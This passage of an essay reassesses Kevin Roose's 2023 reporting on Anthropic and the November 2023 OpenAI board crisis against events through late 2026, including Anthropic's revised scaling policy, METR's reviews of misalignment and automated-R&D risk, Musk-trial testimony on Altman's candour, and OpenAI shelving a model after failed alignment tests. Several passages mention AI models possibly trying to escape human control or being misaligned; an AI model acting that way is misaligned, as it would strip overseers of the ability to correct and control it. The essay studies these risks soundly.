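Some of this now looks wrong. Marcus predicted that errors in automatically written code would probably persist for decades, and he doubted that noncoders could get such systems to work well except in narrow uses. By October 2026, one of Anthropic's critics was complaining that Claude led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. But the point about method stands, because a journalist who learns about a product from the people selling it needs to check what they say with someone else.

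By that standard the Anthropic profile does fairly well, and certainly better than the columns Marcus and Defector had in mind. Roose reported the suspicion that fear was a form of marketing, and a leaked plan to raise as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as any then available. He asked whether it was hypocritical to warn about a race while running in it. He told readers that he found one of the chief executive's three arguments less convincing than the others, and he did not claim that the product was safe. Still, Liang is the only outside expert he quotes by name. He includes nobody who thinks the whole danger is imaginary, and no independent researcher assesses Constitutional AI. Amodei answers his critics at length, but the profile includes no response from them. The most fitting criticism is that Roose found Anthropic's anxiety reassuring just after explaining why it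 might not last.

### Kaplan's forecast in 2026

Kaplan's window of five to ten years from July 2023 runs from mid-2028 to mid-2033, so it has not begun yet. If his colleagues were wrong, they seem more likely to have been too cautious. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and the tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of its abilities. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to measure. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

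Very few college graduates could do that either. AI models have arguably already passed Kaplan's bar on most work that a person can do by typing, but it is doubtful whether they "genuinely" meet it. A graduate can spend months learning a job and can usually tell which part of a vague assignment matters, and the weaknesses METR found were in abilities like these.

### The safety race and mission drift

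Mann told Roose that he hoped for "a safety race", in which companies would compete to say that their models were the safest. Two months after the profile, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer quotes the policy's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

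For a while Mann's hope looked reasonable. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies also built filters against bioweapon requests. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside their own companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

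But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The third version of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and replaces some hard commitments with public goals. Anthropic's stated reasons are that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. In a remark that Semafor repeats, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

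GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place, and that it added regular public reports on risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word. Roose had worried about what would happen when safety began to hurt the company's competitive position, and its executive gave competition as the reason for the change. The change shows that the promise was weaker than it had sounded, but it does not prove that anyone's motives changed, because a person who always believed that falling behind would be bad for safety might make the same decision.

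The company's practice has been mixed as well. In August 2026 it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Nobody had noticed for eleven months. During Roose's visit, Amodei had said he constantly worried that the model would do "something terrible that we didn't pick up on", but in this case the company missed a failure of its own safeguards.

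In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing ability to build its successors. Cotra says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Karpf thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, even if he is sincere.

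Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. They include the lost promise to pause, deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei admitted some mistakes and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including a delayed model and strict biological safeguards. He said much of what Calvin disliked resulted from Anthropic's old strategy of staying at the frontier so that others would follow its example. That is probably right, and it makes "drift" slightly misleading, because the strategy Roose heard about in 2023 always required Anthropic to keep up.

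### What METR could see

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions. This is far more access than a newspaper could get, and the team knows how to test a model.

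METR's review of 20 October came from an earlier arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

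The first assessment under closer access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. It again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. The public therefore still has to take a good deal on trust, although it can now rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the low risk found so far will be less reassuring as they improve.

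### Why nobody can score the 20% estimate

The worker who gave a 20% chance of destruction "within the next decade" was making a forecast that runs until July 2033. Humanity's survival until December 2026 is almost no evidence against it. If he spread the risk evenly over the ten years, he would have expected a 93% chance of humanity surviving this long. Someone who began with equal confidence in his estimate and in an estimate of zero should now favor zero by about 52 to 48. If he expected most of the danger to come later, when AI is more powerful, the evidence is even weaker.

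Humanity's survival to 2033 wouldn't settle it either, because he thought survival was four times as likely as destruction. Forecasters usually test such numbers by checking, across many predictions, whether the events they called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time, but nobody can do that with the end of humanity. The alternative is to measure the danger more directly by finding out whether AI systems would try to escape human control and whether they could, but Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for this.

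## Explaining a decision from outside: the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

Roose had spent weeks studying Anthropic, but he had only five days to make sense of the crisis at OpenAI.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive of a company worth as much as $90 billion without consulting its investors. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which Newton wrote during the crisis, traces this unusual power to 2015. The founders considered a government-funded project but saw no feasible way to get one. They decided against an ordinary startup because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control superintelligence, so they set up a nonprofit. Within four years they had learned that even $1 billion pays for only a limited amount of large-model training, and they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit so that investors could buy in. Microsoft became the largest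 investor. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, and the board's duty was to the mission of safe and beneficial AGI, even at the investors' expense.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur and researcher at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement.

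### Five days in November

On Wednesday 15 November, Roose and Newton interviewed Altman for Hard Fork. Altman had suggested a conversation about AI's long-term future, and they asked him about copyright, open-source models and how to avoid worst-case scenarios. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document the next day dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced the dismissal on Friday, and Brockman quit in solidarity. Over the weekend Altman and Brockman negotiated a possible return, while the remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site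 Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research division to run, Sutskever apologized for his part in the firing, and more than 95% of the staff threatened to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back. Murati was the first to sign their letter. Altman returned on Tuesday. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new three-member board, alongside Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

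Newton had just spoken to Altman and was as stunned as anyone. He and Roose released the interview that Monday, after an emergency discussion of the weekend's news.

### Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan

Roose's column, which Portside reprints in full under the title *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, came out on Wednesday 22 November. He argued that the crisis was "most importantly" a fight between two visions of AI. In one, AI is a tool like the steam engine or electricity that could bring prosperity and make businesses a great deal of money. In the other, it is closer to an alien life form that people must restrain in case it takes over and kills everyone. Roose called the sides Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan, and declared that Team Capitalism had won.

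Roose had good evidence about who had won. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats. Taylor had led the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk, Summers considered technological change a "net good", and Microsoft could expect a larger say. Roose thought this outcome may have been inevitable, because people who wanted to slow AI down were unlikely to keep control of it once so much money was at stake.

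He had much less evidence about why the board had fired Altman. The directors' only public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision was not a response to anything in the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Shear wrote on Sunday that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". The main hint that safety had played a part came from Sutskever, who told employees that the firing was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some of them took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast.

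Roose cites none of these statements in the column, including the board's own. He reasons from the fact that people who had come to AI partly out of fear of it fired a man who was selling it, and that businesspeople then replaced them. Newton had much the same information on Monday and read the evidence better. He set out the conflicting explanations, pointed to Altman's side ventures (including a planned chip company that might speed up AI), and wrote that the reason for the firing remained as confusing as it had been on Friday.

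The people involved don't fit the two teams very well either. D'Angelo ran a technology company, voted to fire Altman and then stayed on the board that supposedly represented the winners. Sutskever voted for the firing, then signed the letter demanding its reversal. Altman, the leader of Team Capitalism, had signed the CAIS statement in May.

### What the board and executives said later

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This directly contradicts Roose's explanation. The firm also found that the "not consistently candid" statement accurately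 gave the board's reasons, that the directors had acted in a hurry without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI had already rehired Altman, so it had an interest in this result, but the finding about trust matches what the people who fired him have said since.

In May 2024, Toner told *The TED AI Show* that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" resorted to "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This last complaint seems to weaken WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety, because a board responsible for safe AI cannot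 do its job if the chief executive misinforms it about safety checks, even when it has no concerns about any particular product.

Two books published in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, drew attention to the executives' role in Altman's ouster. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Hagey shows that Murati and Sutskever, rather than the independent directors, set the ouster in motion, and Hao corroborates nearly all of her account. Murati complained of Altman's "toxic" management. Sutskever thought Altman was dishonest and was terrified that Altman would find out he and Murati were talking to the board. This is hard to reconcile with a story in which outsiders from the safety movement imposed their fears on a company.

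In the spring of 2026, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers wanted to make Altman look untrustworthy, so they took sworn testimony from several people involved in firing him.

Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she cited problems with Altman's honesty and candor, and his resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a longer list, which adds his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two senior managers. Safety comes up in her account mainly as one of the subjects on which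 she says Altman misled the board, and neither list includes a dispute over it.

McCauley's complaint was also mostly about honesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she sorted the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior executives, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said this mattered because she doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Even when she described a dispute over a safety paper, her complaint was about lying. Toner had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, and according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

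Murati called her own criticisms of Altman "completely management related". She testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he at times deceived her. But the most serious episode she described concerned safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release, and Altman told her the legal department had decided that one model did not need its approval. In *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Musk's lawyers identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Their paid expert on nonprofits, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

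Still, Murati had wanted Altman to stay. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her fear that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field reports that Toner testified Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's support could have made the board's decision legitimate, and was bitter that she withheld it.

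Sutskever connected Altman's character to AGI most directly. In a 52-page document for the independent directors, he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His safety argument was about whether Altman was fit to run the company, not how fast OpenAI should release products. In a deposition before the trial, he admitted that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her stories with the other people in them. He did not know, for example, whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review after all.

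Roose was therefore wrong about the immediate cause, but WilmerHale's summary makes him look more wrong than he was. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever recalled in his deposition that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission. An ordinary corporate board would not talk like that. The old directors did believe AI was too dangerous to leave to a man they distrusted, but they came to distrust him because of how he treated them and his executives.

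Altman denied the accusations, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Asked in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His accusers were not neutral, since Murati and Sutskever now ran rival AI companies, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when he returned. But Sutskever's stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion, gave him a strong reason not to damage the company. Murati had put some of her complaints in writing in September 2022, so she did not invent those for the trial.

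On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that this ended the case before the jurors could weigh its merits. Fortune (2026) quotes the judge as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, which was about the deadline. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict has no bearing on whether Altman lied to his directors or why they fired him. A ruling on the merits would not have settled those questions either, because it would have been about whether OpenAI had misused the $38 million that Musk gave it.

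### The column's forecasts

Roose wrote that the battle between the two views "appears to be over". But in September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had given some of the gloomier estimates of 2023, to its nonprofit board. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. An OpenAI director was now plainly expressing Team Leviathan's view. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, calls the appointment closer to a public relations move. The appointment came amid an outcry over the Hugging Face break-in and about six weeks before a legal deadline to add a director.

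Employees were also fighting over safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the October firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The dispute doesn't show which side is right, but it suggests that the conflict over safety at OpenAI didn't end in 2023.

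Roose's most precise forecast was that cautious directors on the new board would have no veto and, unlike the old board, could not shut the company down in an instant. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Ukrainian in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Cautious directors could therefore block a release if they win the committee's support. They do not control the company, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors, all except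 Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the for-profit's board.

The old board's experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on formal powers. Four directors had full legal authority to fire Altman, but they had to reinstate him within days because nearly all the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A safety committee that blocked an important product might face the same pressure.

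Roose's account held up worst on Anthropic. He called its legal form, a public benefit corporation, one of "the last vestiges of the old era" of AI. Three years later, Anthropic was one of OpenAI's main rivals and was preparing to go public. OpenAI's for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation too, in the 2025 restructuring. Roose may still have been right to doubt that the form protects anyone from market pressure, since both companies adopted it while raising enormous sums.

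The column's last sentence, "Full speed ahead", held up well for more than two years. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she saw the company focus less on research and more on commercial products. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI closed over roughly two years, the last just before the Hugging Face break-in, and notes that the company dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. By the time of the trial, OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion.

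The forecast looks weaker after September 2026. That month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The cancellation shows that OpenAI would hold back a flagship product, but not that the safety committee made it do so. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

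On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This is a Leviathan position in Roose's scheme, though he had described the two men's return to OpenAI as Leviathan's defeat. It is still only a proposal and depends on competitors agreeing to it.
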